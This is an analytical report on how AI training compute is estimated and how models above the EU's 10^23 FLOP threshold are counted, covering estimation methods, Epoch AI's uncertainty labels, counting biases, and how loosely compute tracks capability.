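A much larger error comes from counting every parameter of a mixture-of-experts model. The open language model in *OLMoE* (2024) has 7 billion parameters, uses 1 billion of them for each token and trained on 5 trillion tokens:

| Parameters counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active only (correct) | 6 × 1 billion × 5 trillion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold |
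| All (wrong) | 6 × 7 billion × 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, above the threshold |

The mistake is easy to make because developers often advertise the larger number. The Commission's annex also defines the parameter count in the formula as the total, which is correct for the dense models it was written for. Providers enter the total on the EU's *Model Documentation Form* too, so an official who used the form's figures to check a provider's compute could get a result several times too high. The hardware method avoids this problem because the chips do arithmetic only for the active experts.

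### Which of the two to prefer

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess about utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators because it is simple, applies to any technique and doesn't require developers to reveal their model's design or the size of its training data. Cloud companies could also help confirm the chip-hours.

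The two recommendations suit people with different information. A developer can read its utilisation from its logs, so it barely suffers from the hardware method's main weakness, which is having to guess that figure. An outsider usually can't see those logs, but can often find the parameter and token counts of a downloadable model. The choice of utilisation within Epoch AI's typical range can alone change the hardware estimate by a factor of 1.7, and many models are within that factor of 10^23 FLOP.

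When both kinds of information are available, it's useful to compare the two estimates. Erben and colleagues found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models in Epoch AI's database, and cite earlier work that found the methods usually agree within a factor of two. Their annex suggests combining the estimates with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower one. For Llama 2-70B, the estimates are 7.7 × 10^23 and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so the choice of average makes almost no difference. It matters more when the estimates are far apart, but then it's better to find out why they disagree than to average them.

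### Inferring compute from test scores

If a developer discloses neither its hardware nor the model's size and data, benchmark scores may be the best remaining evidence. Epoch AI used them to fill in missing compute values, a method called imputation, in its 2025 search for models above 10^25 FLOP. Staff collected scores for models whose compute they knew and fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. For a model with undisclosed compute, they read off the compute that matched its score on each curve and took the median across benchmarks.

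Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The smallest model in the published results used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about seven times the 10^23 threshold, so the test provides little evidence of the method's accuracy near that threshold.

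Epoch AI adjusted for improving methods by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It still didn't impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others and better methods would have made the estimate too high. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, a group that includes many of today's leading models, because they do extra computation while answering and so may score higher than their training compute would suggest. Small models that learned from a larger model pose a similar problem, since they can also score higher than their own training compute would suggest.

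Studies of how test scores depend on compute have to exclude imputed figures, as Epoch AI advises. Staff chose each figure because it matched the model's scores, so the model will appear close to the curve relating scores to compute, whatever its real compute was. If a developer got the results normally expected from 10^24 FLOP with only 2 × 10^23, imputation would put the model at 10^24, and the improvement would not show up in a study that used this figure. With enough such models, compute would also seem to predict scores better than it does. Epoch AI's database has a field for the estimation method, which makes these entries easy to remove.

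### The Commission's eight sample models

The annex to the EU guidelines applies the first two methods to eight unnamed models, which the Commission uses to support its claim that 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model of about a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. The last column below shows what happens if the true total is up to 30 percent higher or lower than the estimate, the margin that the Commission allows providers.

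| Model | Parameters | Reported training | Commission's estimate (FLOP) | Position allowing for 30% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (language) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 | Below |
| B (images) | 1 billion | 200,000 A100-hours | 10^23 | Uncertain |
| C (language) | 600 million | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 | Uncertain |
| D (language) | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 | Above |
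| E (language) | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 | Above |
| F (language) | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 | Above |
| G (language) | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 | Above |
| H (language) | 1 billion | 370,000 H100-hours | 6.5 × 10^23 | Above |

For Model A, the calculation is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Model C has less than a sixth as many parameters but trained on eleven times as many tokens, so it exceeds the threshold and Model A doesn't. (Whether that makes it more capable is a separate question.)

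Model G's dataset had only 61 billion tokens, but the developer went through it 164 times during training, for a total of about 10 trillion. Counting the dataset only once would give an estimate of 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

The estimate for Model B depends on the assumed utilisation. The Commission uses a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50 percent, the top of Epoch AI's typical range:

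200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

At 40 percent, the total would be 8.6 × 10^22, below the threshold. Any utilisation under about 46 percent gives the same classification.

Model H has the least certain estimate of the eight, although the Commission's figure is well above the threshold. Its size and chip-hours match those on the model card for Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, which lists 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens. Counting operations from these numbers gives at most 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the threshold.

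For both sets of numbers to be correct, the chips would have had to run at about 5 percent utilisation, far below the usual range. The hours may also include work that the formula doesn't count. Meta trained the model to imitate the outputs of two larger ones, but it lists the time spent generating those outputs separately, so this probably doesn't explain the gap. The harmonic mean of the two estimates is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the threshold, and the ordinary average is three times that, but neither resolves the disagreement. Meta made the model by pruning, which means removing parameters from a larger trained model. Epoch AI counts the training of a reused model, which would probably put this one above the threshold under either estimate.

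The Commission's overall claim is more reliable than these two estimates. Using 40 percent utilisation for Model B and the lower figure for Model H reduces the median of the eight estimates only slightly, from about 1.6 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

### How much error the EU and Epoch AI allow

Under the EU guidelines, providers can estimate training compute by any method, as long as they judge the true total to be within 30 percent of the figure they report. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers may have to make the estimate before training ends. Providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainty.

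If a provider reports a figure between 7.7 × 10^22 and 1.43 × 10^23 FLOP, the true total could therefore be on either side of the threshold. The annex doesn't explain how to classify such a model. Model B's two estimates, at 40 and 50 percent utilisation, are within 30 percent of each other. A provider without good utilisation records could defend either one, and the choice would determine whether the model met the compute part of the EU's test.

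In the *Model Documentation Form*, providers must give the AI Office, on request, the compute, parameter count and amount of training data to at least two significant figures, and the chip-days to at least one. The office could then use both methods to check the compute figure, though for a mixture-of-experts model it would also need the number of active parameters. National authorities receive only the order of magnitude of the compute. A provider that rounds 7 × 10^22 to the nearest power of ten would report 10^23, and the authority could not tell from that figure alone whether the model exceeds the threshold.

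Epoch AI has to allow for much larger errors, since it works mostly from public information. Epoch AI gives its entries one of three labels, each of which stands for a 90 percent confidence interval:

- **Confident** means within a factor of about 3 either way. An entry qualifies if the developer reported the details, or if staff had to assume only an ordinary utilisation rate.
- **Likely** means within a factor of 10. An example is MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers reported a week on one V100 but not the number format or how they used the chip, which could change the total by a factor of four.
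- **Speculative** means within a factor of about 31. These estimates rest on plausible ranges for unreported quantities such as training time. Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example.

The label describes the least certain of three values: compute, parameter count and dataset size. That is usually the compute, but an entry with a precise compute figure can still have a poor label if its dataset size is uncertain. The labels are also broad. GPT-3's training compute is known to within several percent because OpenAI published its parameter and token counts, but the highest label available is "Confident". Epoch AI marks speculative entries with a small question mark on its charts, but this warning is lost if someone copies only the number into a spreadsheet.

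### From labels to probabilities

Epoch AI doesn't publish the probability that each model exceeds 10^23 FLOP, so the figures below are rough calculations from its intervals. They are based on the assumption that the uncertainty is log-normal, meaning that it follows a bell curve centred on the estimate when compute is plotted in powers of ten. An estimate is then as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

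On a bell curve, a 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side. For a "Confident" entry, a factor of 3 is 0.477 powers of ten, so one standard deviation is 0.477 ÷ 1.645 = 0.29. An estimate of 2 × 10^23 is 0.301 powers of ten above the threshold, or 1.04 standard deviations. The probability that the true value is also above the threshold is about 85 percent. The same calculation for other estimates and labels gives:

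| Estimate (FLOP) | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^22 | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| 10^23 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.3 × 10^23 | 65% | 57% | 55% |
| 2 × 10^23 | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 5 × 10^23 | 99% | 87% | 78% |
| 10^24 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 86% |

A model estimated at twice the threshold therefore has a 15 to 37 percent chance of actually being below it. To be 95 percent sure that a model exceeds 10^23 FLOP, a compiler would need an estimate of at least 3 × 10^23 for a "Confident" entry, 10^24 for a "Likely" one and 3.1 × 10^24 for a "Speculative" one.

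By comparison, a provider that reports 2 × 10^23 FLOP and is within the EU's 30 percent margin has used at least 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so its model is above the threshold. The EU margin isn't strictly comparable with Epoch AI's intervals, because the Commission doesn't attach a probability to it.

The table overstates the error for well-documented models, many of which have errors far smaller than a factor of 3. A compiler who has reliable parameter and token counts for a dense model is better off calculating a narrower range from them than relying on the label. The table is more useful for closed models, where a label may be the only published indication of the error.

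### Why errors can inflate a count

Misclassifications don't necessarily cancel out in a count of models above the threshold. Suppose that 200 models truly used 5 × 10^22 FLOP and 100 truly used 2 × 10^23, and that the estimates have errors of the "Confident" size. About 15 percent of each group would be misclassified, moving 30 models up and 15 down, so the count would be 115 instead of 100. With errors of the "Likely" size, it would be about 131.

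Astronomers call this Eddington bias, after Arthur Eddington, who described it in 1913. Faint objects usually outnumber bright ones, so when a survey has a minimum brightness, measurement errors add more objects from below the limit than they remove from above it. *Studying distant galaxies* (2017), a handbook of methods, explains that this can happen even when the errors are equally likely in both directions.

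The bias depends on how many models are truly just below the threshold, which may differ from the number recorded there. Epoch AI has compute figures for 1,429 models and marks 521 models as possibly above 10^23 FLOP, so at least 908 have figures that put them below it. Many of these are old or tiny and could never be mistaken for large-scale models. Only those close enough to the threshold to be misclassified affect the bias, and if there are fewer of them than models just above it, errors will make the count too low.

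One way to estimate how many models exceed 10^23 FLOP is to add up each model's probability of exceeding it, instead of sorting every uncertain model into "above" or "below". Twenty "Likely" models estimated at 2 × 10^23 would then contribute 13.8 to the total instead of 20, and twenty estimated at 5 × 10^22 would contribute 6.2 instead of 0. A small revision to one model's estimate changes this total by a fraction of a model, whereas it can change an ordinary count by one.

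But adding up the percentages in the table doesn't remove Eddington bias, and can make it worse. In the example with 300 models, the sum would average about 123, further from the true 100 than the simple count of 115. The table treats true values above and below the estimate as equally likely, but twice as many models in the example are below the threshold as above it. A model estimated at exactly 10^23 FLOP should therefore have a one in three chance of being above the threshold, not one in two. Probabilities that take this into account would add up to about 100 on average.

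Astronomers often correct for the bias by simulation. *Interplanetary Scintillation studies with the Murchison Wide-field Array III* (2018), a survey of radio sources, assumed that sources become rarer with brightness at the rate found in an earlier catalogue. It simulated the effect of the errors 10,000 times and used the results to correct its counts. Someone counting AI models could do the same, but would first need a realistic estimate of how many models are below the threshold, which is another reason to start collecting data well below 10^23 FLOP.

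A simulation should also allow for errors that many estimates share. If a dataset's compiler assumes 40 percent utilisation for every model and the real average is 33 percent, the hardware estimates will on average be about a fifth too high. Adding more models won't average out this error.

Reporting a range is simpler and requires fewer assumptions. For its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI counted 33 and named another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out. This gives a range of 33 to 55, but 33 is too high for a cautious minimum because Epoch AI described only 9 of those estimates as high-precision and 10 as speculative, and gave no compute figure for most of the speculative ones. A more cautious range for 10^23 FLOP would run from the number of models whose whole interval is above the threshold to the number whose interval at least reaches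 it. A "Confident" model at 2 × 10^23 would count only towards the upper figure.

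## What the cutoff does to counts and trends

The number of models above 10^23 FLOP roughly tripled in a little over two years. Rahman and colleagues counted 167 confirmed and unconfirmed models in April 2024, and Epoch AI marks 521 in its latest field list, from about mid-2026. Much of that growth would have happened at any fixed threshold as compute got cheaper. The choice of threshold also affects how many of the models are open and which countries they come from.

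### The totals since 2024

| Date | Models above or possibly above 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | 167 |
| October 2024 | 221 |
| July 2025 | 327 |
| March 2026 | 501 |
| Mid-2026 | 521 |

The March 2026 figure comes from *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a student's report on cleaning Epoch AI's data. Neither 2026 figure separates confirmed models from possible ones.

The total rose by 174 in the eight months to March 2026 and by only 20 in the next few months. Developers probably didn't slow down that suddenly. Epoch AI's staff add old models as well as new ones, so the total also depends on how much they have searched lately. Similarly, Malik's copy of the whole database had 946 models from 2024 but only 538 from 2025, most likely because many 2025 models were still missing.

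Counts by release date are better evidence of a trend, at least for years that Epoch AI has had time to search thoroughly. Rahman and colleagues found 21 models released in 2022 and 42 in 2023. They correctly described the pace of releases as accelerating, but the count above a fixed threshold can rise even if the number of leading models stays the same.

Suppose that developers release 100 models a year, with training compute spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from the largest model's down to a hundred-thousandth of it. Each year, 20 of the new models are within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest uses 10^24 FLOP in the first year, those 20 are the models above 10^23 FLOP. If training compute then grows across the whole range by a factor of 4.4 a year, Epoch AI's estimate for notable models, the number of new models above 10^23 FLOP rises to 33, 46 and 59 over the next three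 years, while the number within a factor of ten of the largest stays at 20.

Rahman and colleagues saw much the same pattern at every threshold from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, with a few models passing it first and others following at an increasing rate. The pattern has since repeated at 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was the first model to pass that threshold, in March 2023, and Epoch AI had found 33 such models by mid-2025.

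The number of models with Epoch AI's other labels grew much less. In May 2025, at least 324 models were likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, and 156 of them were notable. In March 2026, Malik found 491 models in the large-scale file, of which 157 were also in the notable file and only 37 in the frontier file. The notable figure may rise somewhat as models accumulate citations. Still, Epoch AI had not marked most of the models added in those ten months as notable.

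### Who and what was above the line in 2024

Of the 81 confirmed models in April 2024, 69 were language models and 5 combined language with images. The other 7 used only audio, images or game data. The "language" category included some models trained to predict protein sequences.

US organisations developed 43 of the models and Chinese organisations developed 19. Six came from the UK, all from DeepMind. Another 10 came from other single countries, and 3 came from international collaborations. Companies working without universities or governments developed 71 of the models, and universities working alone developed 2.

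The weights of 38 models were available to download. The first was Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022. About 33 of the 38 took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP to train. The largest, Falcon-180B from the United Arab Emirates, took 3.8 × 10^24, roughly a fifth as much as GPT-4.

Twelve of the 19 Chinese models were downloadable, compared with 26 of the other 62, so a cutoff that removes downloadable models will tend to remove Chinese ones too.

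### Raising the cutoff to 10^24 and 10^25

*Compute-intensive models*, a table that Epoch AI put online, lists 225 models above 10^23 FLOP, the newest from March 2025. It is detailed enough to repeat the 2024 breakdown at higher cutoffs:

| | Above 10^23, April 2024 | Above 10^24, March 2025 | Above 10^25, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 81 | 90 | 20 |
| Downloadable | 38 (47%) | 42 (47%) | 3 (15%) |
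| US developer | 43 (53%) | 49 (54%) | 14 (70%) |
| Chinese developer | 19 (23%) | 28 (31%) | 3 (15%) |

The first two columns show that a cutoff ten times higher, applied a year later, gave almost the same number of models and the same share of open ones. The US row isn't quite consistent, because the 2024 figure leaves out international collaborations and the 2025 figures include those with a US partner.

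In April 2024, raising the cutoff to 10^24 FLOP would have removed most of the open models. By 2025, removing most of them required a cutoff of 10^25. Of the 90 models above 10^24, 8 of the 39 released by the end of March 2024 were downloadable, compared with 34 of the 51 released afterwards. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek released many open models of that size in the later period. The rise in the downloadable share is probably smaller than these counts suggest, because developers of closed models publish less about compute and more of their models are missing from the table.

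The country shares change even more. In the same table, China accounts for nearly a third of the models above 10^24 FLOP and about one in seven of those above 10^25. The second share is based on three models, ByteDance's Doubao-pro and two versions of Zhipu AI's GLM-4, and Epoch AI inferred the compute of one of these from the model's benchmark scores. In its separate mid-2025 search, Epoch AI found 4 Chinese models among the 33 above 10^25, or 12 percent.

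A higher cutoff also changes which kind of model came first, from game-playing models to language models. At 10^23 FLOP, the earliest models are DeepMind's two Go programs from 2017, which qualify only because Epoch AI counts self-play. The first language model at that scale was Google's chatbot Meena in 2020, followed by GPT-3. Rahman and colleagues found no game-playing models above this threshold after 2017. At 10^24 FLOP, there are no game-playing models, and the earliest entry in the 2025 table is FLAN, a Google language model from September 2021. At 10^25 FLOP, the earliest model is GPT-4.

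Specialised models also become rarer as the cutoff rises. Only four of the 90 models above 10^24 FLOP clearly have nothing to do with language: two biological models, a video generator and Nvidia's Cosmos, which generates video for training robots. None of the 20 models above 10^25 FLOP is of this kind. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list does include three video generators (OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google DeepMind's Veo), but without compute figures.

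### Models just above the line and models built on others

A much smaller change in the cutoff can also affect the counts. At least 12 of the 225 models in *Compute-intensive models* are within about 10 percent of the 10^23 threshold, and the table lists 10 of those as downloadable, so a slightly higher cutoff would remove mostly open models. At 10^25, 3 of the 20 models are within about 10 percent of the threshold. Small totals, and percentages calculated from them, are more sensitive to such changes.

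One of the 12 is Luminous-extended, a language model from the German company Aleph Alpha. Its training compute is 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP when estimated with the usual formula and 1.21 × 10^23 when estimated from chip time. Epoch AI used the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is 1.002 × 10^23. The harmonic mean, which Erben and colleagues suggest, would be 9.8 × 10^22, below the cutoff, so the choice of average determines whether the model counts towards Germany's total of large-scale models.

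Models built on other models have a bigger effect. Epoch AI includes the original model's compute in each derived model's total, so a small amount of fine-tuning can produce a new entry far above the threshold. Nvidia fine-tuned one of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models with about 10^20 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists the result separately at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Google's PaLM has four entries, one for the original and three for versions with further training.

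Of the 90 models above 10^24 FLOP, 18 started from another language model in this way. Without them there would be 72 models, 29 of them downloadable, and the open share would fall from 47 to 40 percent. Some of the 18 took a lot of new training. DeepSeek used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to turn its V3 model into the reasoning model R1, and that additional training alone exceeds the 10^23 threshold. Epoch AI left fine-tuned models off its unconfirmed list, so adding the confirmed and unconfirmed models together combines a count that includes fine-tuned models with one that excludes them.

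### Checking a published count

Epoch AI has published three different counts of models above 10^23 FLOP for 2020. Rahman and colleagues give 11 in their summary but only two further down. On a page from October 2024, Epoch AI gives five "by 2020".

Part of the difference comes from comparing annual and cumulative totals. Two models, Meena and GPT-3, came out in 2020. Adding the two Go programs gives a cumulative total of four. The later figure of five could include a model that Epoch AI found in the meantime.

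Eleven fits neither kind of total for 2020, but it may be the cumulative total for the end of 2021. Adding the 21 models released in 2022 gives 32, the October page's total for 2022. The match could be a coincidence, since Epoch AI had revised its data by then, but this explanation is more plausible than 11 models in 2020. The error changes the apparent growth, which is about sevenfold from 11 to 81 but about twentyfold from four to 81.

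If 32 is right, the April 2024 data also includes only 7 models released in the first quarter of 2024, since 81 − 32 − 42 = 7. That pace looks slower than in 2023 because Epoch AI had had less time to find the newest models.

The October page's "known compute" total of 221 and its count of 198 language models both include the unconfirmed models. When it announced its data hub, Epoch AI described a collection of "over 180 models" trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. That figure must also include unconfirmed models, because the confirmed total was only 127 as late as October 2024.

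The March 2025 table has 225 models with compute estimates, but The Stack reported 201 in July. Epoch AI may have removed some fine-tuned models, or the journalists may have used an older number. The October page has a heading stating that almost half of models are downloadable, but the text below it gives their number as 0, presumably because the real figure failed to load.

The UK's total rose from 6 models in October 2024 to 41 in September 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the EU's rose from 14 to 45. New models can't explain all of the British increase. In 2024, Epoch AI classed Google DeepMind's models as multinational, but its March 2025 table labels models such as Gemini as American, British and multinational. If Epoch AI later counted every model with a British label, that change alone would have added all of Google DeepMind's models to the UK's total.

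Counting a model once for each country also makes the shares add up to more than 100 percent. The September 2025 page still attributes over half of the models to the US and a quarter to China. If the total was about the same as in July, the EU and the UK together had another 26 percent, which puts the sum above 100 percent before South Korea, Japan and other countries are counted. The wording about the US and China may also have been out of date, because it had barely changed since 2024.

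People who download the data can also miscount the models in it. DataHub's copy of the files, *Epoch Data on AI Models*, lists about 3,600 rows for the large-scale file and about 21,600 for the full database, while Malik found 491 and 3,237. DataHub probably counted lines of text instead of models, because many cells contain line breaks, and Malik had to fix 5,538 of them. A program that reads the format properly avoids this error.

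Country names need cleaning too. When several organisations from one country work on a model, the database repeats the country, as in "China,China". Of the models with only American developers in Malik's copy, 1,041 listed the country once, 199 listed it twice and 55 listed it three times. Counting only exact matches for "United States of America" would miss the last two groups, about a fifth of the total.

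### How others use the figures

Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global trends, has made several from this dataset, each counting models differently. *Cumulative number of large-scale AI models by domain since 2017* starts early enough to include the two Go programs. *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* gives annual figures, divided between industry and academia. A cumulative line can rise every year even while the number of new models falls, so readers need the annual chart to see whether the pace is changing.

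Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) starts in 2019, after the Go programs. A model with developers in several countries counts once for each, so adding up the countries would count some models more than once. A separate line on the chart shows the world total. The 2026 data is incomplete, according to the notes.

The chart uses Epoch AI's large-scale file, which almost certainly includes models not confirmed to be above 10^23 FLOP. In March 2026, the file had nearly as many rows as there were models marked as possibly above that threshold. Our World in Data doesn't mention removing the unconfirmed models in its notes.

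The investment firm BOND reused the country figures in a 2025 report as evidence that the US and China lead in large language models. The report's footnote says that the models are confirmed to exceed 10^23 FLOP, which is wrong if Epoch AI compiled the file the same way in 2025. The chart also begins in 2017, when the only models above the threshold were Go-playing systems, not language models. The count is weak evidence of leadership because it gives a fine-tuned copy of Llama the same weight as GPT-4. Among the 20 models above 10^25 FLOP, the US was much further ahead of China than among those above 10^24.

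Epoch AI's data includes Go programs and DNA models, which the EU criterion excludes. It also includes Whisper v2, OpenAI's speech recognition model, at about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Whisper produces text but does little besides transcribe and translate speech, so it resembles the transcription model that the Commission gives as an example of one too narrow to qualify. Yet in July 2025 The Stack set Epoch AI's count beside the EU criterion and wrote of "at least 201 such models", as if all of them met it.

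EU law also applies to models that a provider places on the EU market, while Epoch AI counts models wherever they are and whether or not anyone can use them. It lists 13 of the 90 models above 10^24 FLOP as unreleased, including PaLM. Others are available only in some places. For example, the licence for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large doesn't cover use in the EU, according to Epoch AI's notes.

The 18 models built on others are a further source of mismatch with an EU count, which would normally merge a developer's own later versions with the original model. Among the companies that built on another developer's model, none comes close to the one-third threshold for becoming a provider, except perhaps the Chinese company Tigerobo. It added between 16 and 26 percent to Llama 2's training compute, depending on which figure in Epoch AI's notes is right.

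Counting each model only once, 26 of the 90 are unreleased or built on another model. Adding the DNA model Evo 2 makes 27, or three in ten, that an EU count would probably leave out or merge with another entry. The share among all 201 could be higher or lower. An EU count would also have to add any models that are general despite using less than 10^23 FLOP, and small commercial models that Epoch AI hasn't found. Readers could get a sense of scale from the figure of 201, somewhere in the hundreds, but could not learn from it how many models the rules covered.

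People who build compute data also advise on where thresholds should be. Erben and colleagues, for example, used Epoch AI's database in the Joint Research Centre study that recommended a higher threshold for systemic risk. Few people know this data well, so regulators have good reason to consult those who do. But a policy study and a press chart that give similar numbers may both be using Epoch AI's estimates, and would then share any errors in them.

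## Whether crossing the line shows that a model matters

A model can matter because of what it can do, because people could cause serious harm with it, because it changed how other researchers work, or because many people use it. Training compute is fair evidence of a model's capability, weaker evidence of its risk, and poor evidence of its influence or use. Most arguments for relying on compute were made with thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP in mind, and some don't apply to a threshold as low as 10^23.

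### The case for compute, and how much of it applies at 10^23

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk through a series of correlations. More compute usually lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting text), and a lower loss usually comes with greater capability. Greater capability usually brings greater risk, because people can misuse the model for more dangerous purposes and rely on it for more important work. None of these correlations is perfect, so compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk.

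Supporters of a compute threshold defend it mainly on practical grounds. Compute is known early, outsiders can check it, and it is hard to manipulate. A developer who uses the same method with less compute gets a worse model, but may be able to lower a benchmark score with little loss of ability. Training also costs more as compute rises, so a high threshold does not affect small companies.

The crudeness matters less if the threshold is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler compare it to how the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before doing a thorough risk assessment. A crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. The test results should then determine what else the developer has to do.

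Some of these advantages shrink at 10^23 FLOP. Renting the chips for that much training costs about $200,000, so the threshold doesn't single out rich companies. Outside checks are also harder. A cloud provider will notice a customer who rents tens of thousands of chips, but one server with eight H100s can perform 10^23 FLOP in a year. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler considered thresholds above, at and below the frontier. They described the lowest range, 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, as a very cautious choice, and the bottom of that range is ten times 10^23.

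That is a good reason not to treat 10^23 as a sign of danger, and the EU doesn't. The duties linked to the threshold are mostly about documentation and copyright. Heim and Koessler themselves argue that copyright and privacy risks arise at any level of compute, so rules about them should cover all general-purpose models. The Commission therefore needs a number that separates general models from narrow ones, and a model can be general while far from the frontier.

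### A stronger model below the line and a weaker one above it

Two of the Commission's sample models show how loosely the 10^23 threshold follows capability. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and is below it, while Model C has 600 million and is above it. The Commission doesn't name them, but their sizes and training data match Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, from 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, from 2025. Both companies published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which guessing gets about 25 percent. GPT-3 is included for comparison:

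| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Position | Predicted loss | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | Above | 2.00 | 44% |
| Phi-3-mini (matches Model A) | 7.5 × 10^22 | Below | 2.04 | 69% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (matches Model C) | 1.3 × 10^23 | Above | 2.18 | 53% |

The only model below the threshold has the best MMLU score. It beats Qwen3-0.6B by 16 points and GPT-3, which used four times as much compute, by 25. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scores about 83 percent against Qwen3-0.6B's 60. The comparison with Qwen3-0.6B isn't exact, because Microsoft tested a version fine-tuned for chat and Alibaba's figures are for the model before fine-tuning. That difference is unlikely to account for the whole gap on MMLU.

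The predicted losses come from a formula that DeepMind researchers published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is error that remains at any scale. The term with N is the error due to the model's limited size, and the term with D is the error due to limited data. For Qwen3-0.6B these are 0.42 and 0.07. Its 36 trillion training tokens have almost eliminated the error from limited data, and longer training would not reduce the error from its size. For Phi-3-mini the terms are 0.22 and 0.13, which add up to less. Microsoft got a lower predicted loss from less compute by dividing it more evenly between parameters and data.

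This doesn't explain GPT-3's result. The formula gives GPT-3 the lowest loss, but GPT-3 has the lowest MMLU score. The formula doesn't account for differences in training data or methods, and both improved between 2020 and 2024. Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini on heavily filtered web pages and on text written by other language models. If the EU counted the computation used to write that text, as it does for the 10^25 threshold, Model A might not be below 10^23 FLOP.

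The ranking also depends on the test. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, GPT-3 scored 71 percent and Phi-3-mini 64 percent, although the test conditions differed. Microsoft attributes Phi-3-mini's weakness here to its small size, which limits how many facts it can store. Someone who wanted a model to recall facts could reasonably prefer GPT-3, which is older and larger.

### Algorithmic progress

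Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made a prominent case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast, so a fixed threshold may soon be obsolete. One of her examples is Falcon-180B, which took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Within a year of its release, the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed it. By the usual formula, Meta used about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train Llama 3 8B, less than a fifth of Falcon's total.

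Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker gives too little weight to the limited role of thresholds in existing rules. Falcon-180B and Llama 3 8B are both above 10^23 FLOP, so a filter at that level would catch both. Heim and Koessler also distinguish progress from evasion. Better methods usually arrive gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust, and a company can't just choose to reach the same capability with less compute.

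The time regulators have depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, developers could have matched GPT-3's text prediction four years later with about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a twentieth of the 10^23 threshold. Even at the slowest rate in the interval, they would have needed only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

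Algorithmic progress may help models of some sizes more than others, which a halving time doesn't capture. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the earlier work implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much worse the models got. These experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations from the literature accounted for less than another tenfold.

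Most of the rest came from changes whose benefits grow with scale, especially the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The researchers concluded that progress for small models has been much slower than people had assumed. The link between the 10^23 FLOP threshold and capability may therefore weaken more slowly than the eight-month figure suggests, though better training data, which helped Phi-3-mini so much, could make it weaken faster.

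Algorithmic progress also raises a question of fairness. Legislators often want laws to be technologically neutral, treating products according to what they do and not how companies make them. A compute threshold can impose duties on a wasteful developer and spare an efficient one whose model is just as good. The EU partly addresses this objection by letting evidence about a particular model override the threshold.

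### Distillation, reinforcement learning and longer answers

Developers can also improve a model in ways that its compute total barely reflects. A student model that learns from a larger teacher benefits from the teacher's training, but most counting rules leave that training out, so the student's compute can be a poor guide to its capability. A regulator may still know the teacher's developer already, because a capable teacher will usually be far above 10^23 FLOP. This helps less if a different company developed the student, or if the student's weights are public and the teacher's are not.

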